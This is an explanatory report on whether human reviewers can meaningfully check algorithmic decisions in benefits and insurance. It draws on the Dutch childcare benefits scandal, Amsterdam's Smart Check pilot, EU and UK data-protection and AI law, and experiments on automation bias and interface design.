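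Reviewers saw neither the score nor the indicators behind it. They checked the application against the legal conditions and asked the parent for documents. They could not tell whether the model had selected a family because of a distant nursery, a low income or a foreign passport, so they could not judge whether the reason made sense or warn anyone that nationality was a recurring factor.

Britain's DWP also hides its model's score from staff, but it can also test the model's selections using a random control group. The Dutch department reviewed some random applications as examples for training the model, and added review results to the training data. A reviewer who does not know why the model selected an application can report only whether the application was correct, not that an indicator is misleading. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën concedes that the department did not properly examine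 the model's output as a whole until late 2019, and recommends better feedback between reviewers and data specialists.

### The model's share of the scandal

Better explanations would not have prevented much of the harm, because it came from how the department responded to mistakes it found. Until the end of 2019, it applied the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution was enough for it to stop the benefit and reclaim everything already paid.

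Suppose a nursery costs €10,000 a year. The state pays €9,600, and the parent owes €400 but pays only €350. The model flags the application, partly because the parent's contribution is small. According to the minister's letter, this indicator often carried a lot of weight. If the screen showed this reason, the reviewer would check the payments and find the missing €50. The family could then lose the €9,600, even though the explanation had worked as intended.

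Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and describes several other policies that made the consequences worse. The department had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it an incentive to reclaim benefits whether or not the accusation was right. It often refused to tell parents which document was missing. If parents it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments. Staff also used nationality independently of the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

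The benefits agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), found that about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people whom the model selected for either benefit are officially recognised victims of the scandal. The government had already compensated 19,000 parents by mid-2021, so most victims seem to have come under suspicion in some other way.

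The study also compared 600 childcare applications that the model had selected with 600 that the department had reviewed because the amounts were high. Excluding files that the researchers had chosen because they belonged to known victims, 146 of 500 applicants in the first group and 145 of 500 in the second were later recognised as victims. The agency found no sign that reviewers treated the model's selections more harshly.

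That is reasonable evidence about how staff handled the files, but it does not show that the model did no harm. The researchers drew equal numbers of files for each outcome (benefit stopped, cut, unchanged or raised), so the comparison cannot show whether families the model selected lost their benefits more often. They also did not judge whether any selection or decision was right. The model influenced which families were reviewed, and the law and the fraud policy made a review dangerous for them.

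### Amsterdam's alternative

In Amsterdam, a caseworker looks at every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over choosing whom to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

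Smart Check used 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine. In its basic form, the model learns a separate curve *f* for each feature *x* and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}=b+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_{15}(x_{15})$$

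The contribution of each feature is therefore part of the model itself, and no other software has to estimate it. If the number of addresses adds 25 points, correcting a mistake in that field lowers the score by exactly the amount that the curve shows. This avoids the problem in the burst-pipe example, where the display understated how much finding the invoice would lower the score. (Developers can also add terms for pairs of features, which then appear as separate contributions.)

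According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, the algorithm made clear which data had led to the label "research-worthy". The entry does not describe how this looked on an employee's screen. One employee would check whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. The city also wrote instructions and trained staff to guard against automation bias.

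The first employee can check reasons like these against the applicant's file. If the model flagged an applicant mainly for having several recent addresses, the file may show that she left a violent partner and moved between shelters. A reviewer at the tax authority would have had the same file but no indication that the addresses were the main reason for the flag.

### Bias tests and reweighting

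The city defined Smart Check as fair if people who had done nothing wrong were equally likely to be investigated, whatever their group. The first version failed this test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, although it used neither nationality nor gender as a feature.

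The developers ran the same test on the city's caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

Caseworkers' bias may have contributed to the model's bias. Smart Check learnt from 3,400 past investigations, so its training data left out everyone the city had not investigated. Suppose caseworkers are too quick to suspect Dutch applicants, and find errors in 40 of 100 investigations of Dutch applicants and 60 of 100 investigations of non-Dutch applicants. A model trained on these results will learn to treat features common among non-Dutch applicants as signs of risk, even if the two groups make errors equally often among all applicants.

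The developers corrected the model by reweighting the training data, giving less weight to people with non-Western nationalities who had made significant errors and more to people with Western nationalities who had made them. In the invented example, counting each of the 60 non-Dutch errors as two-thirds of a case gives 40, against 40 cases without errors. Counting each of the 40 Dutch errors as one and a half cases gives 60, against 60 without errors. Both groups now have a weighted error rate of 50%, so the model is less likely to treat features associated with nationality as warning signs. Lighthouse Reports' own analysis confirmed that the reweighted model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

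### The recipients' council and the developers

The city's privacy advisers and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. Its members first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. The city cut the number of features and dropped age at their urging, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

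A low fraud rate makes false alarms hard to avoid. If 30 out of 1,000 applications were fraudulent, a model that caught 24 of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would send 121 people to investigators. Of those, 97 would have committed no fraud.

The developers could answer that caseworkers also raise many false alarms, and that Smart Check looked for significant errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, said the aim was to check only the people who needed checking. Until 2007, the city had visited every applicant at home. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, defended it as a scientific test that the city would end if the model did not work. He thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal.

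Comparing the model with caseworkers is the right way to judge whether it would reduce wrongful investigations, but it does not address the council's objection to testing the model on people who depend on the benefit. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients with their cases, also worried that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct.

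### The pilot

Smart Check scored real applications from April to July 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that the model was still biased in this pilot and no more effective than the caseworkers it was supposed to replace. The city ended the project as political pressure grew. Lighthouse Reports dates this to autumn 2024, while the Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as the end of the system's use. The register entry still says that the model is better than staff at choosing whom to investigate and treats most groups more equally, but the pilot did not support these claims.

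A model can pass a bias test on old investigations and fail on new applications because the people are different. The 3,400 past cases covered only people whom somebody had found suspicious or otherwise worth investigating, whereas the pilot covered everyone who applied. Reweighting balanced the past cases but could not guarantee balance among the new applicants.

The pilot provides little evidence on whether the reasons helped staff, since the city did not compare reviewers who had them with reviewers who did not. The reasons may have helped some reviewers dismiss bad flags. But even with an interpretable model and a careful review process, the selection was neither fair nor more accurate than the caseworkers' own.

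### Patterns that no single file reveals

The benefits agency's staff reviewed 2,400 files for the 2024 study and found that none mentioned nationality, although the scorecard had used it for years. Someone reading those files one at a time could easily have concluded that nationality played no part in the process.

Showing reviewers the indicators would have exposed that one, but not necessarily others. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) reported an analysis of about 79,000 people whose applications staff had reviewed after the model selected them. Single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. The analysis also drew attention to an indicator called "age of citizen service number", which sounds like an administrative detail but, according to the department's documents, was meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands.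 A reviewer who saw it on a list might well have taken it as a sign that the model ignored nationality, much as relevant-looking words reassured participants in the biography experiment.

Even a suspicious reviewer would have trouble detecting unequal treatment, because she sees only the people the model flags. Suppose 1,000 applicants have done nothing wrong, 700 with a Western nationality and 300 with a non-Western one. If the model wrongly flags 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, reviewers receive the files of 70 innocent Westerners and 60 innocent non-Westerners. The model would seem to flag Westerners slightly more often, yet an innocent non-Western applicant is twice as likely to face an investigation. To see this, a reviewer would need to know how many people in each group the model did not flag.

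She would also need many cases. With 100 innocent applicants instead of 1,000, the model would wrongly flag about 7 out of 70 in one group and 6 out of 30 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. An employee who handles a few dozen files a month will not notice the difference, however good the explanation of each flag is.

Usually only the organisation has the data to make this comparison. The 2022 analysis of the childcare model came more than two years after the department stopped using it, and it compared the people selected with all recipients, not with those the model should have selected. Some over-representation was to be expected, because people with low incomes receive the largest benefits. In Amsterdam, privacy law prevented the city from giving journalists the records of individual applicants, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them on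 the real data and returned only the totals for each group.

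## What the law counts as meaningful human review

Suppose the handler of the burst-pipe claim reads the score of 70 and the two reasons listed under it, late filing and a missing invoice, then refuses the claim without opening the attachments. A person made the decision, but she did little more than pass on the score. Whether the law counts this as human review depends on where the policyholder lives and what kind of payment he asked for.

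### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. Read literally, Article 22 does not cover the burst-pipe refusal, because a handler clicked the button.

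The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made that reading harder to rely on in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the lending decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

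The CJEU wanted to close a gap that could leave loan applicants without an explanation of their scores. SCHUFA could decline to explain a score because it had not refused the loan, and the lender could not explain it because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates scores. The burst-pipe claim closely resembles this case if the insurer buys its risk scores from an outside company. The resemblance is weaker if the insurer built the model itself, because it then knows how the score was produced and also makes the decision. A court might still find that the score determined the outcome, but the SCHUFA judgment does not require that finding.

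If Article 22 applies, the insurer would probably argue that automated decisions are necessary to perform the insurance contract. It would then have to let the policyholder ask for a person to review the decision, and that person might open the third attachment. A benefits agency would normally need a law that authorises the automated decision.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks used the score. An insurer's records may not settle the same question, because a high rate of agreement between handlers and the model does not show whether the handlers read the files. Nor does a lower rate. If handlers randomly chose 200 of 1,000 claims that the model recommended refusing and paid them, the insurer would appear to rely on the model less, even though nobody had read the files.

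### What the policyholder can find out

In a second case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The referring court said the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how.

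An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the customer to receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The CJEU held that neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

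For the burst-pipe claim, the insurer could say that with the invoice on record the score would have been 20, and the software would have paid automatically. If the policyholder had filed on time but without the invoice, the score would have been 30, just inside the review band. The policyholder would then know to send the invoice again. The SHAP list would have misled him because it understates how far the invoice would lower the score. A narrative explanation could also fail the court's test if a language model wrote a plausible rationale after the event, because the insurer would not have described the procedure it "actually applied".

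The policyholder has this right only if the refusal, or the score behind it, counts as an automated decision. If a handler made the decision, the policyholder can still ask for his personal data, but Article 22's safeguards and the explanation that goes with them do not apply. Insurers therefore have a reason to describe their handlers as decision-makers, whether or not the handlers actually decide.

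### Benefits and insurance under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) partly fills this gap. Article 86 lets a person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the organisation based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III and the decision significantly harmed the person's interests. The decision does not have to be based solely on that output, so a claimant has the right even if an assessor made the decision. However, Annex III covers benefits much more fully than insurance.

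| Use of the model | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| A public authority assesses eligibility for essential benefits or services, or grants, cuts, stops or reclaims them | Yes |
| An insurer assesses risk or sets prices for a person's life or health cover | Yes |
| A private health insurer decides whether to pay a claim | Unclear: the list mentions risk assessment and pricing, not claims |
| An insurer decides a household or car claim | No |
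| A foundation screens projects for a prize | Generally no |

The burst-pipe claim is therefore outside these rules, while a welfare application in Amsterdam would be inside them. (A listed system can escape if it only does narrow or preparatory work without significant risk, but not if it profiles people, which a model that scores claimants normally does.)

When a caseworker refuses a benefit on a high-risk model's advice, Article 14 requires the system to have been designed so that she can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The design must also enable her to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, the agency must choose people with the competence, training and authority for the job. Awareness can help, since warnings made people check more carefully in one experiment on automation bias. But it is a modest requirement,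 because someone can know about the bias and still follow a wrong recommendation.

Khanna and colleagues argue that the Act rests on a mistaken premise, because explanations made the medical students in their experiment less accurate whenever the recommendation was wrong. They estimate that giving explanations selectively, mainly to less competent doctors, would be worth 43% more than always giving them. Their warning about explanations is fair, but they overstate what the law requires. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for an organisation to interpret its output and use it appropriately. An agency could plausibly comply without attaching a written explanation to every recommendation.

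The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them shortly before. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it presumably has little effect before then.

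### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

Britain has rewritten this part of its own version of the GDPR. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, says the provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

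An insurer may now let software refuse the burst-pipe claim without fitting the refusal into one of the old exceptions, but it must tell the policyholder about the decision and let him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, so an agency that handles disability benefits has less freedom to automate. Ministers can also specify by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval, which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

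For the intelligence services, the Act counts a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The burst-pipe handler had that opportunity and didn't use it, so her refusal would be a human decision under this test. It probably would not be one under the ordinary test, which requires human involvement to be "meaningful".

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has set out its view in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

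- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects meaningful human review of every decision, so spot checks are not enough. It also expects a record of what the reviewer did. It lists denial of insurance or benefits among the effects that can make a decision significant.

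The ICO has already applied the test to people in much the same position as the handler. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of an ICO report on recruitment, covers employers whose software scores job applicants. Most of them said the tool only supported their managers' decisions. In the ICO's case study, a manager sees every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green rating, and has been trained to review them all. But he concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated.

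By that reasoning, the burst-pipe refusal is automated too. Another policyholder, whose file the same handler read properly, received a human decision, but neither policyholder can tell which kind he got. The insurer's safest course is to offer the four safeguards to everyone it refuses. It would then also not have to prove how closely its staff read each file.

Two of the criteria do not fit well with what reviewers do. The data behind the burst-pipe recommendation were a late date and an empty invoice field. A handler could take both into account, as the fifth criterion asks, and still miss the invoice, because the mistake lay in what the data left out. The fourth criterion is hard to apply to DWP's system for benefit advances. Its staff do not know that a model sent them the case, so they cannot understand the model's logic, but they are also unusually independent of it. DWP could reasonably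 answer that its model only chooses which requests to review. The ICO also says that its list of criteria is not exhaustive.

The guidance may still change, as Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described it in August as not yet final. The ICO will draw on it for a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. The underlying idea is older than the Act. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) relayed the ICO's view that decisions might count as automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. It also said that reviewers should be confident that they can override the system without penalty.

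### Who may refuse care in California

California goes further than the EU or Britain in specifying who has to decide, but only for health cover. Under SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, if a health insurer's software recommends refusing a knee scan as not medically necessary, the software may not itself refuse, delay or change the care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

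The tool itself may not rely solely on data about a group of patients. The law covers algorithms and "other software tools" as well as AI, so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing, as Cigna does of PxDx, that its system is not AI. Insurers can still automate approvals.

A physician who refuses the scan after reading only the score and the reasons below it has the right licence but has not considered what the law requires her to consider. This is hard to prove, because SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and her signature does not show whether she opened the notes. California law also requires insurers to give patients the clinical reasons for a refusal, and to give the treating provider the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. The provider can then phone the physician and ask what she concluded from the notes.

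### One explanation, two readers

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, explanations are meant to help an assessor reach a decision, while under Article 86 and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment they are meant to help the affected person challenge one. The CJEU says explicitly that the explanation exists so that people can express their point of view and contest the decision, but it did not consider whether the same text would help a bank clerk.

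Suppose the insurer writes one explanation for both the policyholder and the claims handler: "We recommend refusal because the claim was late and no repair invoice was supplied." The policyholder can see what is wrong because he knows that he was in hospital and that he sent the invoice. The handler knows neither fact, so to her the explanation is a clear reason to refuse. The brevity and plain language that the court asks for make the explanation easier for him to contest, but possibly also more persuasive to her.

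The handler would get more from a note saying that the software searched only the first of the email's three attachments. She needs that note before she decides, along with some idea of how often the model is right about similar claims. The policyholder would have little use for the note. After the decision, he needs to know what the insurer decided, which facts it used, what would have changed the result, and how to appeal. An insurer that drafts his letter first, to satisfy the law, and then shows it to its handlers as an explanation has given the policyholder what he needs but may have left the handlers worse off.

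### What developers write when a policy tells them to explain

Software developers often have to write the explanations that these requirements call for. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) asked 194 graduate students on a software engineering and machine learning course to explain a model that screens photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Most of the students had done some work or research in the field. The task took about eight hours and called for a general description of the system, such as a handbook for nurses, and an explanation of an individual result, such as a handout for the patient.

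In the first experiment, the 124 participants received a policy that was either one sentence long or included a detailed list of requirements. Some versions stated that the purpose was to help people work with AI, some that it was to preserve people's dignity, and others stated no purpose. Neither the level of detail nor the stated purpose made much difference to what participants wrote. In the second experiment, the researchers told 70 students which readers to write for and graded them on whether they complied with the detailed policy.

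Grading raised compliance with most of the requirements, though only 20% of participants reported which personal data the model used and 47% gave a way to report misuse. It improved quality much less. Across both experiments, the researchers judged that readers would need machine learning expertise to follow 88% of the solutions. Only four of the patient explanations met the required reading level for 13- and 14-year-olds. Almost half of the individual explanations highlighted parts of the eye image but left the highlighting unexplained, and one participant printed a row of SHAP values for the pixels along the image's top edge.

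Some participants reported the model's accuracy for different groups of patients but did not tell the nurse to take more care with the groups for which it was poor. Grading made participants more likely to consider how people would use the system. Many participants in the first experiment claimed to comply when they plainly had not, so an agency should not rely on its developers' own assessment of whether they have complied.

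The students had no access to nurses or patients and little training in writing for them, and a grade is a weaker sanction than a fine. The researchers also relied on their own judgment of the explanations instead of testing them on the intended readers. Still, a few participants wrote clear explanations under the same conditions. In one handout, the participant named the condition, said it could lead to blindness and told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently. The handout was well written for a patient but would not help a nurse work out whether the model had misread the photograph.

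### Whether to require review that often fails

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks bad explanations are only part of the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, they rely on people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. Second, if people can't do this, their oversight gives false reassurance, which a government can use to justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who signed off on the decision.

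The evidence since then mostly supports the first point. Food-assistance caseworkers followed wrong suggestions on questions they could have answered alone. Swedish caseworkers exercised the kind of independence the ICO asks for, but on average they did worse than the algorithm they overrode. Requiring meaningful human involvement therefore does not guarantee good decisions. The second point is harder to test, but UnitedHealth does defend nH Predict by pointing out that doctors make the final decision.

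The usual reply is that human review does more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, including respecting the dignity of those affected and providing someone to hold responsible. A policyholder who contests a refusal gets a hearing and may bring a fact that no model had. The reviewer then has a far easier task than the original handler, who had to spot one bad recommendation among hundreds of good ones, because the policyholder can say where to look, for example that the invoice is in the third attachment.

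This argument is a good defence of review on request, but a weaker defence of requiring a person to approve every refusal. Few people appeal, so first decisions still need to be usually right even when a hearing is available. A reviewer who has no power to change the result can offer only courtesy. A caseworker with too many files can also be wrongly held responsible instead of the managers who bought the model and set her workload.

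Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its particular form of human oversight works. Both would go through public review before the agency uses the algorithm. None of the rules applied to the burst-pipe claim requires such evidence. The insurer has to show that the handler had authority, training and access to the file, but not that handlers in her position catch the model's mistakes.

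## Designs that keep the assessor's judgement in the decision

An employer that wants assessors to catch the model's mistakes can change when they see its advice, what the screen shows, and how the office checks their work. Researchers have tested several changes to the screen, mostly on people recruited online. There is much less direct evidence on how offices should check assessors' work.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

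If the burst-pipe file opens with a recommendation to refuse, the handler starts from the model's answer. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this and prompts her to think about the case herself. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried this with AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system made suggestions with explanations, but misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to decide before seeing it and could then revise their answer, had to click to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

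When the suggestion was wrong, participants who were shown it straight away followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. Participants with a forcing design followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. Those without any AI system were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The three forcing designs did about equally well.

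Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference. Participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. Forcing helped when the suggestion was wrong, so it must have hurt when the suggestion was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. If the same rates held in an office where the model was wrong on 10% of cases, forcing would lower overall accuracy by two or three percentage points. It would be worth using only if accepting a wrong suggestion were worse than rejecting a right one.

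Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted or liked their system more did worse when its suggestion was wrong, so if an employer lets staff choose the screen they like best, the staff may catch fewer errors.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations. The designs were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a milder version that shows only part of the explanation, leaving people to work out the rest. In tasks on finding the shortest path and correcting text, partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full ones reduced it more. People can easily check a full explanation in these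 tasks, as in the maze experiments.

A handler who assesses 60 claims a day would lose half an hour to a 30-second wait on each one. Deciding before she sees the model's output takes as long as reading the file, which she is supposed to do anyway. But she can also type "refuse" after two seconds and then confirm it, so she needs enough time to read the file first. An office could require a first judgement on a random tenth of claims. This would slow down only those claims and give the office the record it needs to measure how much handlers rely on the model.

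### Evidence on both sides, without a recommendation

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes the usual display as "recommend and defend", because the system gives an answer and then justifies it. Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The assessor chooses a possible outcome to examine, and the system gives evidence for and against it. For the burst-pipe claim, the handler could ask what evidence supports paying and what evidence supports refusing.

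Showing people the evidence for and against each option, without a recommendation, is meant to stop them from simply accepting or rejecting the machine's answer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested this design with 302 people who classified 12 houses as low, medium or high in price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. A third saw only the evidence for the model's prediction, without being told what the prediction was.

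| Display | Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | Chose another answer when it was right | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 min |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 min |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 min |

Showing people evidence on all three prices made them much less likely to agree with wrong predictions and did not significantly increase the time they took. But the researchers had chosen houses so that the model was wrong on half of them. Out of 100 of these houses, people shown the evidence would avoid about 10 more of the model's errors and reject about 3 more correct predictions. If the model were wrong on only 10 of the 100, they would avoid 2 more errors and reject 6 more correct predictions. At these rates, showing the evidence does more good than harm only if the model is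 wrong at least a quarter of the time, or if following a wrong prediction is worse than rejecting a correct one.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from the evaluative approach. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 personal details. In the evaluative version, participants could press one button to see the evidence in favour and another to see the evidence against. The evidence came from SHAP and was shown as charts and text.

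Participants with these buttons had the worst average score, though the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. They took about 52 seconds per person, compared with 41 in each of the two groups that had no help or saw only a recommendation. Only 63% of those with the buttons opened both sides of the evidence every time.

When asked how they had decided, participants without AI mentioned an average of three personal details, while those with the buttons mentioned 1.6. For the group with the buttons, the evidence may therefore have replaced some of their own reading of the case, which the design was supposed to protect.

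Sorting SHAP values into two columns by sign only rearranges evidence the model has already used. An assessor can compare the columns and recover the model's recommendation, but won't find evidence the model didn't use, such as an invoice in the third attachment.

### A simpler signal for loan specialists

Assessors can also give good advice too little weight. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, address this by showing the assessor only whether the model's score is above or below a carefully chosen threshold, not the score itself.

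In an invented example, a loan specialist reads an application and thinks there is a 35% chance that the applicant will repay on time. The model's estimate is 60%, which is the better guide, but she gives the two equal weight. The average is 47.5%, so she refuses the loan. If she instead learns only that the model's estimate is above 50%, and knows that estimates above 50% average 75%, her own estimate becomes (35 + 75) / 2 = 55%, and she approves the loan.

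Simplifying the score can also make her decision worse. If her own estimate were 15% and the model's were 90%, the full score would bring her to 52.5% and she would approve, but the simplified signal would bring her to only 45% and she would not. Whether simplifying helps therefore depends on which kind of case is more common.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested it with 149 American loan specialists, who averaged 12 years' experience. Each specialist decided 50 real loan applications, 10 with each of five displays, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. The researchers knew which applicants had repaid on time, so they could check each decision.

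| Shown with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Full probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 66.6% |

Specialists did significantly better with the 50% threshold than with any other display. Their decisions with it took 42.6 seconds on average, about 7% less than with the full probability. They did no better with the other thresholds than they did unaided, so simplifying the score does not help in itself.

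The right threshold is roughly the point at which someone who had only the model's score would change the decision. If wrongly approving an application costs *a* and wrongly refusing one costs *r*, that point is

$$t=\frac{a}{a+r}$$

The experiment counted the two mistakes equally, which gives a threshold of 50%. An agency that considered a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful approval would set the threshold at 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%.

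The specialists kept the final decision, but the experiment does not show that their judgement added anything. The model had all the information they had, and following it every time would have been right on 82% of applications. Coarsening worked by making them follow the model more often. In a claims office, the handler may have information that the model lacks, and a display that makes her more likely to follow the model could then be harmful. The theory allows for assessors with extra information, but the experiment did not test that case.

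The specialists also disagreed about what they wanted. When they were offered a choice at the end, 69 picked the full probability, 45 the simplified signal and 35 no AI.

### Explanations on request

An office can save reading time by hiding the explanation until the assessor asks for it. In Kornowicz's experiment, people who used buttons to open the evidence were about five seconds faster per case than those who saw it automatically. Hiding the explanation also spares assessors a persuasive text they did not want. But it works only if they open the explanation when it would help, and research by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School suggests they often won't.

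In a study summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real, interest-free $10,000 loan. About 80% chose to see an AI system's risk prediction, but only about 45% chose to see its explanation.

The reason was partly money. Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were keener to see the prediction, but more likely to avoid an explanation that might involve race or gender. In one version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment. The gap almost disappeared when the explanation could contain only arbitrary details. If an insurer rewards handlers for keeping payouts low, they may avoid explanations for similar reasons.

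In a second experiment, participants considered a loan that the AI system had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had spent two years out of work. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learnt that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because they could now discount the label if the gap had caused it. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through this reasoning.

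A claims handler who knows that the policyholder was in hospital could make the same mistake and feel no need to ask why the score is high. With the explanation, she would know how much of the score to disregard. A better design might open the explanation automatically whenever she records a fact that the model lacks.

Another option is to vary what assessors see according to the model's confidence. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people always saw the explanation but saw the recommendation only when the system was more likely to be right. Participants thought more independently and relied on the system too heavily less often. This design doesn't protect against errors the model makes confidently, which may be when assessors relax most. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they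 saw a confident prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best design automates the cases where the model is confident and gives people the uncertain ones along with the full prediction. But showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. An insurer with a review band already divides its cases, so it should not assume that also showing handlers the score adds much benefit.

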